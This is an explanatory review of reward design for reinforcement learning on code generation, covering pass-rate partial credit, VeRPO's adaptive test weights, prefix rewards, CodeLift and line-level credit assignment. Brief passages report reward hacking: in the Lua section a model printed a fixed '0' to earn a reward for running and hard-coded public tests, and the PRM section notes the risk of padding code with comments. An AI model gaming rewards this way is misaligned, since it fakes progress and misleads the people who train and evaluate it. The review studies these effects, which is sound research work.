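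*RefineRL* (2026) gives partial credit only for the tests that a program passes before its first failure. The reward is the square of those tests' share of the suite. In the palindrome example, program D, which always prints 0, fails the first test and gets nothing, where the pass-rate reward gave it 0.2. Program B fails the third of the five tests and gets (2/5)² = 0.16. Program C fails the fourth and gets (3/5)² = 0.36. Squaring makes each test worth more than the one before it. However, B and C each fail one test, and C scores more than twice as much only because its failure comes later. The rule makes sense if the later tests are harder, but otherwise the order of the tests adds noise.

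### Where the updates point

A simple explanation for the disappointing results would be that the pass-rate reward is not really dense. If programs tended to pass either all the tests or none, it would behave much like the binary reward. Li and colleagues ruled this out by examining the groups from a training run in which at least two programs had different rewards. Of these groups, 77.5% contained three or more different values, and 47.2% of the programs in them had a pass rate between 0 and 1. The updates had plenty of differences to work with, so Li and colleagues examined their direction. They used a method that they call a probe:

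1. They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate run and picked problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test. The binary reward has nothing to offer in these cases, so partial credit should help most here.
2. They had DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, write a program that does pass every test. This worked for 392 problems. The model in training never learned from these reference programs.
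3. They calculated the probability that the model would write the reference program.
4. They made one small GRPO update from the 16 failed programs and their pass rates, and calculated the probability again.

The result of the probe is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

Δ = log π′(reference) − log π(reference)

Here π is the model before the update and π′ is the model after it. If Δ is positive, the update has made a correct program more likely. For a small step of size η, calculus gives a useful approximation:

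Δ ≈ η × (A_1 s_1 + A_2 s_2 + … + A_16 s_16)

A_i is the advantage of program i, and s_i, the inner product of two gradients, measures how much making program i more likely also makes the reference more likely. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so if all 16 programs had the same s, Δ would be zero however much their pass rates differed. Δ is positive only if the programs with high pass rates also tend to have a large s. In effect, the probe tests whether programs that pass more tests are also closer to a correct solution, in the sense that learning from them makes the reference more likely.

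Across the 392 problems, Δ clustered tightly around zero. For comparison, Li and colleagues added a rewritten copy of the reference to each group, gave it a reward of 1 and repeated the probe. Δ was then clearly more positive under both the pass-rate and binary rewards. This shows that the probe can detect progress, but it was an easy test, because learning from a near-copy of a program is bound to make that program more likely.

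The probe follows the probability of only one program, but a problem may have many correct solutions, so an update could make another correct program more likely without changing Δ. The probe also covers only one step, and small gains could add up over the hundreds of steps in training.

For 20 randomly chosen problems, Li and colleagues measured how each program separately affected the probability of the reference solution. In many groups, some programs raised it and others lowered it, and Li and colleagues conclude that these effects cancel out. But mixed effects are normal in GRPO. If every program in a group shares some code with the reference, those with positive advantages will raise its probability and those with negative advantages will lower it, even when the ranking is perfect. The pattern is a problem only if the wrong programs get the positive advantages, so the researchers also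 needed to know which failed programs were promising.

### Failed programs that score well

One of their examples is a problem about a grid of whole numbers. For each cell, the program must multiply all the other numbers in the grid and give the remainder after division by 12345. One attempt multiplied the entire grid into one enormous number, then divided it by each cell. This brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before the numbers became so large that it ran out of time. A good solution avoids the enormous number, for example by keeping one running product of the cells before the current one and another of the cells after it, and taking remainders along the way. Another program in the same group was closer to the reference solution but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The pass-rate reward therefore made the brute-force program more likely and the more promising one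 less likely.

To find out how common this is, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program for the 392 problems against the reference and name the main cause of failure. They counted a program as "helpful" if it was close to the reference and a small fix could plausibly repair it, and as "harmful" if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a rule of thumb or on quirks of the tests, or was too slow.

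DeepSeek-R1 found both helpful and harmful programs in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of these 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In the other 63.5%, the helpful program did at least as well, so the pass rate is unreliable but still has some use as a guide. Li and colleagues also found that 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%) had at least one harmful program with a positive advantage and at least one helpful program with a negative one, though this condition is fairly easy to meet in a group of 16 programs.

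Both figures depend on a language model's labels, so Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other instructions and with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The share of groups in which a harmful program ranked first stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with opposing updates varied much more across the eight results, from 21.5% to the original 57.4%. The original instructions included each program's pass rate, and leaving that out alone lowered DeepSeek-R1's figure to 41.9%.

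The labels also take the reference's algorithm as the standard. The brute-force grid program, for example, does correct arithmetic and fails only because it is slow. A programmer might well write it first and speed it up later. The labels do not show whether a model can improve in the same way.

A pass rate can also mislead when the algorithm stays the same. Program C in the palindrome example, with its missing "+ 1", passed four of the five tests only because four of the five words were palindromes. If the tests were "iiiiiii" and four ordinary words such as "abc", it would pass one test in five, the same as program D, which ignores its input. The number of failed tests depends on which inputs a mistake affects and how many of those inputs the suite contains.

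### A reward for running without errors

Partial credit can also do damage, as an experiment by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues shows. They train models to write programs in less common languages, such as Lua and Fortran, normally with a binary reward. In this experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on Lua and added a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran to the end without an error but gave a wrong answer. This reward ignores the number of tests passed, so it is not a pass-rate reward. It more closely resembles CodeRL's scale, which also ranks a wrong answer above a crash.

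During training, the reward for running grew faster than the reward for passing. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed text such as "0". This is a simple case of reward hacking. If a model solves 5% of the problems and half of its other programs crash, a real attempt earns an average of 0.05 × 1 + 0.475 × 0.2 = 0.145, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time.

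On 105 problems held out from the training data, two models trained this way solved 13.33% and 15.62%, while the model trained with the binary reward solved 24.76%. On a larger benchmark, they scored 18.57 and 20.16, compared with 23.00 for the binary reward. The second gap is less convincing because one of the ordinary runs mentioned above also scored only 19.87. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried a reward based only on the public tests, which appear in the problem statement. The models were very likely to exploit this reward too, for instance by hard-coding those tests.

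The pass-rate reward is harder to exploit because a program has to get some outputs right to earn anything. But this is easy on some problems, such as those with yes-or-no answers, where a program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests.

### Problems that the model never solves

The best evidence for partial credit comes from problems that a model never solves at first. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a benchmark that sorts programming problems into families that share a solution idea. Some families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. The factory can remove a colour from the front, add a colour to the end and send the robot along different routes. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for these factories, so the models could not have seen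 it before. In a family called HAS, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 742 problems from this family and compared three rewards:

- With the binary reward, the model made no progress.
- With the pass-rate reward, it improved for about 100 updates and then levelled off. Fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.
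- With a pass-rate warm-up followed by the binary reward, fewer than 1% of the programs were correct for about 450 updates after the switch. Then the share suddenly rose to almost 100%.

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking", a leap in performance after long training with little visible progress. They present it as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model an algorithm it could not use before, contrary to the view that it only makes existing skills more reliable.

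This result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that the pass-rate reward by itself gives a quick start but no lasting advantage. The results differ on the warm-up, which was decisive on HAS but made no difference on the contest problems. The starting point probably explains much of this difference. After training with the binary reward, the DeepSeek model could solve 77% of its training problems at least once, so the binary reward had plenty of successes to reinforce. On HAS, the binary reward had no successes to reinforce until the warm-up supplied the first few.

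A model seems to need very few initial successes to learn from the binary reward. When Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls, it could already solve some of the easier problems. They used the binary reward from the beginning, and after about 200 updates the share of correct programs jumped to 70%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Fortran problems, which it initially solved in only 0.09% of its attempts when the prompt included some advice about the language. Training with the binary reward still raised its score on their Fortran benchmark from about 0 to 15%.

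The variety of the problems matters as well. All HAS problems need much the same idea, so a success on one helps with the others. During the 450 slow updates, the model wrote about 350,000 programs, all practising that one idea. In the two-stage run of Li and colleagues, many of the problems need different ideas, and the model made only about 150 attempts at each problem after the switch to the binary reward. Sun and colleagues also note that a large mixed collection gives a model too little practice on any single hard problem. A third difference is the unfamiliar language. Some of the benefit of the warm-up may have come from learning to write factories that work at all, whereas a model can already write working programs in Python.

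The warm-up does not always work. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program. Training on easier problems first can be an alternative. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic Manufactoria families, then on a family called REGEX, and finally on HAS, which it mastered almost completely. When they replaced REGEX with COMPR, a family of similar difficulty, the model made little progress on HAS. Like HAS, REGEX involves finding patterns in the tape, while COMPR treats the tape as a binary number.

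Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, reached a more negative conclusion about dense rewards. They tested several methods on a model that had to find a path through a graph and never found a correct one. Neither denser rewards nor incentives for more varied answers got the model to start learning. Adding easier examples to the training data did, with no change to the training algorithm. The task does not involve unit tests, so this does not directly contradict the HAS result, but it suggests that denser rewards do not always help a model that never succeeds.

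The training of CWM, a 32-billion-parameter programming model from 2025, also relied on the choice of problems. Contest problems had an all-or-nothing reward of 1 if the program passed every test within the time and memory limits and the answer had the right format, and −1 otherwise. Later in training, the developers kept only the problems that the model solved between 10% and 70% of the time. The model wrote eight programs per problem. At a success rate of 10%, a group of eight contains both passes and failures 57% of the time, compared with 94% at a success rate of 70% and only 8% at 1%. This selection makes the reward vary within most groups, but it also removes the hardest problems, where partial credit had seemed most useful.

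## VeRPO, a reward that gives hard tests more weight

The pass-rate reward counts every test equally, although some are much harder to pass. In January 2026, researchers at China Telecom introduced VeRPO (Verifiable Dense Reward Policy Optimization), which gives a test more weight when few of the model's current programs pass it. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this partial credit with the usual reward for passing every test.

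### Why easy tests dominate

Let ρ_j be the share of the programs in a group that pass test j. Wang and colleagues measured these shares for Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of about 25,000 contest problems. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests had a ρ_j above 0.8 before any training. The same was true of 58% of the problems in CodeContests and 57% in PrimeIntellect, two other collections. Many tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training.

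To study the effect on training, they write partial credit as a weighted sum:

r_i = w_1 p_i1 + w_2 p_i2 + … + w_K p_iK

Here p_ij is 1 if program i passes test j and 0 if it fails, and w_j is the weight of the test. The pass-rate reward is the case in which every weight is 1/K. Since a test has the same weight for every program, the mean reward of a group of n programs is

μ = Σ_i (Σ_j w_j p_ij) / n = Σ_j w_j (Σ_i p_ij / n) = Σ_j w_j ρ_j

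The group mean is therefore the weighted sum of the tests' pass rates, and when most tests are easy, the easy tests contribute most of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a program beats the mean mainly by passing more easy tests than the other programs do. They call this "cardinality bias".

A high mean does no harm in itself. Subtracting it from a program's reward gives

A_i = Σ_j w_j (p_ij − ρ_j)

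so a test that every program passes cancels out. The trouble comes from easy tests that a few programs fail. One of the paper's examples has 100 easy tests with a ρ of 0.95 and one hard test with a ρ of 0.2. A program passes 90 of the easy tests and the hard one. Suppose the hard test is worth 0.67 and each easy test only 0.15. The program gains 0.67 × 0.8 = 0.54 on the hard test, but it loses 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 because it passes five fewer easy tests than the average program. Its advantage is −0.21, so training makes it less likely even though it passed a test that four out of five programs fail.

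### How VeRPO sets the weights

VeRPO calculates the weight of each test from the current group of programs:

w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N(ρ_j) + δ)

The numerator shrinks as more programs pass the test, and α, which is 2 in the experiments, sets how fast. N(ρ_j) is roughly the number of tests with a pass rate close to ρ_j, including test j itself. The paper calculates it as a smooth count, called a kernel density estimate:

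N(ρ_j) = Σ_k exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²)

A test with exactly the same pass rate adds 1 to the count, and a test with a very different pass rate adds almost nothing. The kernel width σ determines how similar the pass rates have to be for a test to add much to the count, and δ is a tiny constant for numerical stability.

Suppose a problem has eight easy tests with a ρ of 0.9 and two hard ones with a ρ of 0.1. Program X passes the eight easy tests. Program Y passes six easy tests and both hard ones. Both have a pass rate of 0.8. With α = 1 and a narrow kernel, N is 8 for the easy tests and 2 for the hard ones:

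weight of an easy test = exp(−0.9) / 8 = 0.051

weight of a hard test = exp(−0.1) / 2 = 0.452

score of X = 8 × 0.051 = 0.41

score of Y = 6 × 0.051 + 2 × 0.452 = 1.21

The group mean is 0.46, so X gets an advantage of −0.05 and Y gets 0.75. With the pass-rate reward and no division by the standard deviation, both would get 0.06. If the problem had 80 easy tests instead of eight, passing all of them would still give a reward of only 0.41, because tests of similar difficulty share a fixed amount of weight.

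VeRPO then adds this test-level advantage to a second one, which comes from the binary reward:

A = A_all tests + β × A_test level

The experiments use β = 1 and don't divide either part by the standard deviation. If no program in the group passes every test, the first part is 0 and only the partial credit contributes. If some programs succeed, the first part keeps near misses from scoring almost as well as correct programs. With the weights above, passing all ten tests would earn 1.31 in partial credit, only 0.10 more than program Y's score. The reward for full success widens that gap by almost 1.

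VeRPO also works in multi-turn training, where the model has up to four attempts to write a program and sees the results of running each one before trying again. Each attempt has its own test-level advantage, but the attempts share one all-tests advantage. The reward for full success shrinks by 5% with each attempt, from 0.95 on the first to 0.81 on the fourth.

The weights depend on which tests the current programs fail most often, so a program's score can differ from how close it is to being correct. In the palindrome example, half of the programs pass "abc" and three quarters pass each of the other tests. With α = 1 and a narrow kernel, "abc" has a weight of 0.61 and every other test has a weight of 0.12. Program B, which fails only on repeated letters, scores 0.96. Program C, which is missing a "+ 1", scores 0.47, below the group mean of 0.66. Both programs need one small correction,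 and the pass-rate reward treated them alike. VeRPO would encourage B and discourage C only because program D, which always prints 0, fails "abc" and happens to pass "iiiiiii".

### Results

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems, which had 104 tests each on average. They had the model make ten attempts at each problem and tested it on six benchmarks. In single-turn training, where the model gets one try per attempt, VeRPO's average pass@1 was 1.26 points higher than that of GRPO with a binary reward. With multi-turn training and testing, the gain was 3.12 points.

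The single-turn gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. Three similar runs reported by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues differed by about three points on one benchmark, although an average over six benchmarks should vary less. The largest multi-turn gain is harder to attribute to chance. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, GRPO scored 31.61 and VeRPO scored 40.44. A plot of the Codeforces scores during training shows a narrower gap, with GRPO at about 34 and VeRPO at about 40.

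A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved by a similar amount on average, from 52.33 with GRPO to 55.86 with VeRPO. But the gains on individual benchmarks differed, with Qwen3-4B gaining 2.86 points on Codeforces and 6.29 on LiveCodeBench, while Qwen3-8B gained 8.83 and 2.57. The averages are probably a better guide than any one benchmark.

VeRPO also made more of the training data usable. In multi-turn training with the binary reward, 60% to 70% of groups typically gave no signal because all the rewards within each group were equal. With VeRPO, that share was below 25% for most of training. Calculating the weights took about 0.1 seconds per update, less than 0.02% of the training time.

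Wang and colleagues also compared VeRPO with a learned reward model, which is another way to provide dense rewards. The model comes from the AceCoder project, has 7 billion parameters, and predicts the quality of a program without running it. In single-turn training, AceCoder's average was 2.18 points lower than VeRPO's and about 0.9 points lower than the simple binary reward's. In multi-turn training, the AceCoder run collapsed after about 190 updates. Wang and colleagues think this happened because a fixed reward model cannot cover all the kinds of programs that a model may write during training, so it gives misleading scores to unfamiliar ones. This explanation is plausible, but the collapse alone does not confirm it.

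### Which parts of VeRPO help

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B with parts of the method in the multi-turn setting. "Difficulty weights" are the numerator exp(−αρ) without dividing by N. HumanEval-Plus is a version of HumanEval with more tests, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use many software libraries.

| Training signal | HumanEval-Plus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
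|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward (GRPO) | 91.23 | 60.91 | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Raw pass rate alone | 91.69 | 59.45 | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Difficulty weights alone | 91.46 | 59.78 | 41.55 | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| VeRPO's weights alone | 92.31 | 62.12 | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 |
| VeRPO's all-tests advantage alone | 91.58 | 61.58 | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Full VeRPO | 93.14 | 62.52 | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

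According to the paper, the raw pass rate and the difficulty weights both do worse than GRPO when used alone, especially on harder benchmarks such as Codeforces. But the difficulty weights alone score 35.23 on Codeforces, 3.62 points above GRPO. They do score below GRPO on LiveCodeBench and both versions of BigCodeBench.

Some of the improvement came without partial credit. With only VeRPO's all-tests advantage, the model scored 34.68 on Codeforces, which accounts for 3.07 of the 8.83 points gained. This version still uses a binary reward, but it favors success in fewer attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. Favoring fewer attempts could have helped, as could dropping the division if the GRPO baseline kept it, but the gain could also be due to chance.

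Combining the all-tests advantage with the raw pass rate or with the difficulty weights gave Codeforces scores of 35.75 and 35.11, hardly better than the all-tests advantage alone. Only VeRPO's complete weights added much, another 5.76 points. On this benchmark, correcting for the number of similar tests seems to matter more than favoring hard ones. The paper illustrates why with another example, a problem that has 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and another passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones. Difficulty weights alone favor the first program because the easy tests are so numerous, while VeRPO's weights favor the second.

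Whether the second program is better depends on what makes the hard tests hard. In programming contests, hard tests often have large inputs that only an efficient program can handle within the time limit. A program that passes them but fails some easy tests may have the right algorithm and a bug in a special case. Giving hard tests more weight would help with the grid problem above, where a slow brute-force program outscored a more promising one. Repeating Li and colleagues' probe with VeRPO's weights would show whether the weights make correct programs more likely.

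### Difficulty levels and test order

VeRPO was not the first reward to favor hard tests. *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi's report on a model with 7 billion parameters, borrows an idea from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest that divides each problem into subtasks and awards points for each one. Xiaomi sorted the tests into difficulty levels by how many programs from several models passed them. There are two versions of the reward:

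- In the strict version, a program earns the points for a level only if it passes every test in that level and in all easier levels.
- In the soft version, the tests in a level share its points equally, and a program earns the points for each test it passes.

The soft version in *MiMo* corrects for the number of easy tests, because adding more tests to a level does not increase its total points. VeRPO does much the same without fixed boundaries between levels, and recalculates the difficulty for every group. *MiMo* compares its two versions with the ordinary reward only in a plot. The finished model scored 57.8 on LiveCodeBench, up from 52.3 before reinforcement learning, but training also included mathematics problems and other changes to GRPO, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the levels.

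*RefineRL*, from April 2026, uses the order of the tests instead of their measured difficulty. Its reward is the square of the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure. The table shows these rewards for programs X and Y, assuming that the easy and hard levels are worth half a point each and that Y fails the last two easy tests.

| Reward | Program X (eight easy tests) | Program Y (six easy, two hard) |
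|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| VeRPO's test-level score | 0.41 | 1.21 |
| Difficulty levels, soft | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Difficulty levels, strict | 0.50 | 0 |
| Squared prefix, easy tests first | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Squared prefix, hard tests first | 0 | 0.64 |

The strict levels and the squared prefix with easy tests first favor X, because a program must pass the easy tests before it can earn anything for the hard ones. VeRPO and the soft levels favor Y. *RefineRL* does not describe sorting the tests by difficulty, so either of the last two rows could apply.

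Even so, the squared reward did well in an experiment with a newer version of Qwen3-4B. The table shows the scores on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems. The linear reward is the same share of the suite, not squared.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65 | 55.21 |
| Binary | 64.22 | 55.36 |
| Linear prefix | 68.23 | 59.86 |
| Squared prefix | 70.40 | 61.57 |

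Most of the gain over the binary reward came from partial credit, and squaring added about two points. The paper attributes the gain from squaring to the smaller reward for early tests, which reduces the incentive to exploit them. The experiment did not include the ordinary pass rate, so it does not contradict the disappointing results for that reward. The training was also unusual in that about half of the prompts asked the model to re-examine or repair one of its own earlier programs.

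### Why a simpler reweighting brought no gain

Li and colleagues also gave hard tests more weight and found no improvement. Their version differs from VeRPO in several ways that could explain this.

They set the weights before training, so a test that was hard at the start kept its high weight even after the model had learned to pass it. VeRPO bases its weights on how the current model performs, so a test loses weight as it becomes easy. Their version also did not divide each test's weight by the number of similar tests, so many easy tests could still outweigh a few hard ones.

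VeRPO also has a separate advantage for full correctness. Without it, the Codeforces score fell from 40.44 to 37.62, and scores on the other four benchmarks in the comparison also fell. In Li and colleagues' version, a correct program still earned the highest reward, but nothing else distinguished it from a program that failed a single easy test.

The number of turns may also matter. Li and colleagues trained their models to write one program per attempt, and in that setting VeRPO gained only 1.26 points. Partial credit may be more useful when the model can build on a partly correct program in its next turn. More turns also mean more programs per problem, up to 40 instead of 10, which makes the estimates of ρ less noisy.

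VeRPO and GRPO were about level on Codeforces for the first 50 updates. VeRPO's lead appeared after about 80 updates and lasted until the end, so it does not look like the early lead that faded in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

In *CodeLift*, another team (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later compared fixed and changing weights on a different task. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to fix problems in existing software. Most of the tests that check the model's patches cover functions that already work, so they pass before the model changes anything. Under the pass-rate reward, breaking a working function therefore tends to lower the reward more than fixing the problem raises it. On average, the penalty was 3.7 times as large as the reward for progress. Training with the pass-rate reward soon collapsed, and fixed difficulty weights also led to a clear decline.

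VeRPO's weights, adapted to this task, avoided the collapse. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, the model scored 34.45 with VeRPO's weights and 34.63 with the binary reward. On the Python problems of SWE-bench Pro, which often require changes to several files, it scored 19.50 with VeRPO's weights and 16.54 with the binary reward. This is only partial evidence for weights that adjust to the model, because the adapted VeRPO also kept its all-tests advantage, while the fixed weights were used without it.

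VeRPO treats tests as similar if they have similar pass rates, even if they check unrelated functions and different programs pass them. CodeLift, proposed by Xu and colleagues, instead groups tests that gave the same result on every patch and gives each group a single weight, which is higher when more distinct kinds of patches fail it. In one case, every patch passed four of the nine tests. Of the other five, three checked for the same kind of warning, one checked the list of public names, and one checked an existing function. Of these five, one patch passed only the three warning tests, and a second patch passed only the other two. A reward based on the fraction of tests passed gave the first patch the higher score, 0.78 to 0.67, although it got only one of the three behaviors right. CodeLift's weights gave the second patch the higher score, 0.63 to 0.38.

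With these weights alone, the model scored 35.83 on SWE-bench Verified and 19.88 on SWE-bench Pro, slightly higher than with the adapted VeRPO. Adding separate credit for intermediate versions of a patch raised the scores to 38.30 and 20.16. Xu and colleagues trained this model only once with each method, so the small differences between the two weightings could be due to chance.

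## From a failed test to the faulty line

VeRPO and CodeLift change how much reward a program earns, but GRPO still applies that reward equally to every token. RLTF could penalize a single line, but only when an error message named it. Program C in the palindrome example, which is missing a "+ 1", produces no such message.

Researchers have tried two main ways of tracing a failed test to the faulty line. One is to run the program beside a correct one and look for the point where the two diverge, which requires a correct program for every problem. The other is to cut the program off at various lines, test many continuations, and train a process reward model (PRM) to predict which lines lead to failure. This requires many more program runs than the first method.

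### Running the program beside a correct one

Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, compare each failed program with a reference solution. Their method, EGCA, first sorts the model's programs into four groups. The percentages are from their training run.

- **Syntax (8%):** The program does not compile, or it crashes. The whole advantage goes to the place named in the error message, much as in RLTF.
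- **Constraint (12%):** The program breaks rules derived from the reference, such as which data structures to use, or its loops and branches differ too much from the reference for a comparison. All tokens share the advantage equally.
- **Logic (35%):** The program resembles the reference and runs, but it fails a test. EGCA looks for the fault.
- **Correct (45%):** The program passes every test and follows the rules. All tokens share the advantage.

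A second language model, the helper, writes the rules. EGCA also adds these rules to the prompt so that the model being trained writes more programs that resemble the reference.

For a program in the logic group, EGCA takes the first test that failed and runs both programs on its input. It records the values of the variables after each block of code, about 12 blocks per program on average. Program C could look like this:

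```
1  def longest(word):
2      best = 0
3      for i in range(len(word)):
4          for j in range(i + 1, len(word)):
5              t = word[i:j]
6              if t != t[::-1]:
7                  best = max(best, j - i)
8      return best
```

Python's `range` leaves out its upper limit, so line 4 should end in `len(word) + 1`. The first test that fails is "abc". If the reference is the same program with the correct limit, the two runs begin as follows:

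| Pass through the inner loop | Reference | Program C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i = 0, j = 1, t = "a", best = 0 | i = 0, j = 1, t = "a", best = 0 |
| 2 | i = 0, j = 2, t = "ab", best = 2 | i = 0, j = 2, t = "ab", best = 2 |
| 3 | i = 0, j = 3, t = "abc", best = 3 | i = 1, j = 2, t = "b", best = 2 |

The runs diverge on the third pass, when program C has already moved on to the next starting letter. The variables show when this happens, but not that the limit in line 4 is the cause. In EGCA, the helper has to identify the cause using both programs and both records.

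If a whole program has advantage A and T tokens, each token normally gets A / T. In a logic failure, each token in the faulty span gets A divided by the length of the span and all other tokens get 0, so the total stays the same. In a 200-token program with a 10-token faulty span, each token in the span gets A / 10 instead of A / 200, which is 20 times as much. EGCA uses the earliest difference because an early wrong value can make everything after it wrong too.

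This works as intended if the advantage A is negative. But EGCA uses the pass-rate reward, so a faulty program can still score above its group's mean. In the original example, program C passes 80% of the tests, and the mean of the four programs is 70%. EGCA leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so program C's advantage is +0.1. Under the published formula, all of that advantage would go to the faulty limit and make the mistake more likely. If the other three programs were correct, program C's advantage would be −0.15 and the update would discourage the mistake. Kumar and colleagues illustrate only the negative case.

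An earlier method, *StepCoder* (Dou et al., 2024), makes simpler use of the run by excluding from the update any code that the unit tests never executed. This makes sense because a branch that no test input reaches cannot have caused the result. It doesn't help with program C, in which every line runs.

### How much the helper contributes

Kumar and colleagues trained the 6.7-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-Coder on APPS+, a version of APPS with manually checked tests that Dou and colleagues had prepared for StepCoder. EGCA reached 82.1% on HumanEval and 68.9% on MBPP, compared with 79.0% and 67.4% for GRPO. The difference on HumanEval is about five of the 164 problems. Training with EGCA took 18% longer.

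The best evidence that the location matters comes from moving the advantage to other parts of the program. Placing it on a randomly chosen block gave scores of 79.6% and 67.1%, close to those of GRPO. Placing it at the last difference between the two runs, instead of the first, gave 80.2% and 67.5%.

A harder question is whether the helper passes on its own programming knowledge. Kumar and colleagues tried three helpers. The table compares each helper's own score, where they report one, with the score of the model trained with its help.

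| Helper | Helper's HumanEval | Trained model's HumanEval | Helper's MBPP | Trained model's MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | – | 79.0 | – | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 70.7 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.8 | 82.1 | 79.2 | 68.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | – | 83.7 | – | 67.8 |

The EGCA paper cites as evidence against leakage that the model trained with the smallest helper beats that helper by 8.2 points on HumanEval. But the trained model, DeepSeek-Coder, was already 7.9 points ahead before any training, with a score of 78.6%. With the smallest helper, EGCA did slightly worse than GRPO on both benchmarks. It improved on GRPO only with Claude and with the larger Qwen model, which writes better code than the trained model. EGCA has therefore not been shown to work with a weak helper. This doesn't prove leakage, because a helper that writes better code is probably also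 better at finding faults.

They also trained the model directly on programs written by the teacher, which lowered its HumanEval score to 60.9%, whereas using the teacher's criticism as a reward gave 76.3%. Plain imitation therefore can't explain the gain. This is a fairly weak control, however, because supervised training on APPS+ also lowered this model's score, to 71.9%.

### Other solutions and missing code

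The choice of reference determines which programs EGCA can help. The palindrome problem also has a short solution, which prints 0 if all the letters are the same, one less than the length if the word is any other palindrome, and the full length otherwise. Program C is too different from this reference to compare, so all its tokens get the same advantage, as in GRPO. Program B, which lacks only the case of repeated letters, is now similar enough to compare.

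Even a correct program that passes every test gets a reward of 0 if it breaks one of the rules. Kumar and colleagues report that correct programs with a different structure rarely caused problems in their training, and they suggest exempting any program that passes all tests.

Program B has no faulty line to penalize, because its mistake is a missing case. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by tracing only successful actions on a web page, because the code responsible for a failed action may not exist. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) does use failures. It starts with the code that seems responsible for an unmet requirement and adds related parts, such as the surrounding function and any code that reads or changes the same variables. The larger span is more likely to include the place where the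 missing code belongs, but it also contains more correct code.

### Testing different continuations

Dai and colleagues count a program's opening lines, called a prefix, as correct if at least one of up to 20 continuations passes every test, so they don't need a reference solution.

Checking every prefix would take a lot of computation, so the method uses binary search. It first checks the prefix that ends halfway through the program. If that prefix can still lead to a correct program, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first. A program of 16 lines, about the average length, needs at most five checks and 100 completed programs instead of 16 checks and 320 programs. The line where the shortest rejected prefix ends and all lines after it get a label of −1, and all earlier lines get +1.

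Dai and colleagues used the labels to train a PRM that scores each line of a new program without running anything. They collected the labeled programs from four stages of an earlier reinforcement learning run, so that the training data would include the kinds of mistakes the model makes as it improves. They then used the PRM in two ways.

One was as an extra reward for each line:

reward = binary reward + λ × (sum of the line scores / number of lines)

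λ is 0.25 for a program that fails and 0.025 for one that passes. If the line scores stay between −1 and 1, a failing program can earn at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975, so good line scores can't lift a failing program above a passing one.

The formula also divides by the number of lines to guard against reward hacking. Otherwise, a model could get more reward by writing many lines that the PRM scores highly. Even with the division, the model could fill its program with comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so Dai and colleagues labeled comments 0 when they trained the PRM.

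The PRM's other use was to initialize the value model, the second network that PPO uses to estimate the expected reward. A PRM trained on continuations already predicts whether a program's opening lines can lead to success, which is close to what the value model has to learn. The reward still comes only from the tests, so the language model has no PRM score to exploit.

Dai and colleagues tried both uses on Qwen2.5-7B and on Doubao-Lite, a model of similar size from ByteDance. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

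| Use of the PRM | Qwen HumanEval | Qwen MBPP | Qwen LiveCodeBench | Doubao HumanEval | Doubao MBPP | Doubao LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Value model | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Line reward | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Every version with the PRM did at least as well as the version without it, and using it both ways was best in five of the six columns. On LiveCodeBench's 612 problems, using it both ways gained about 16 problems for Qwen and 10 for Doubao. Most of Qwen's gain came from easy problems, and most of Doubao's came from medium ones. Neither model improved much on hard problems.

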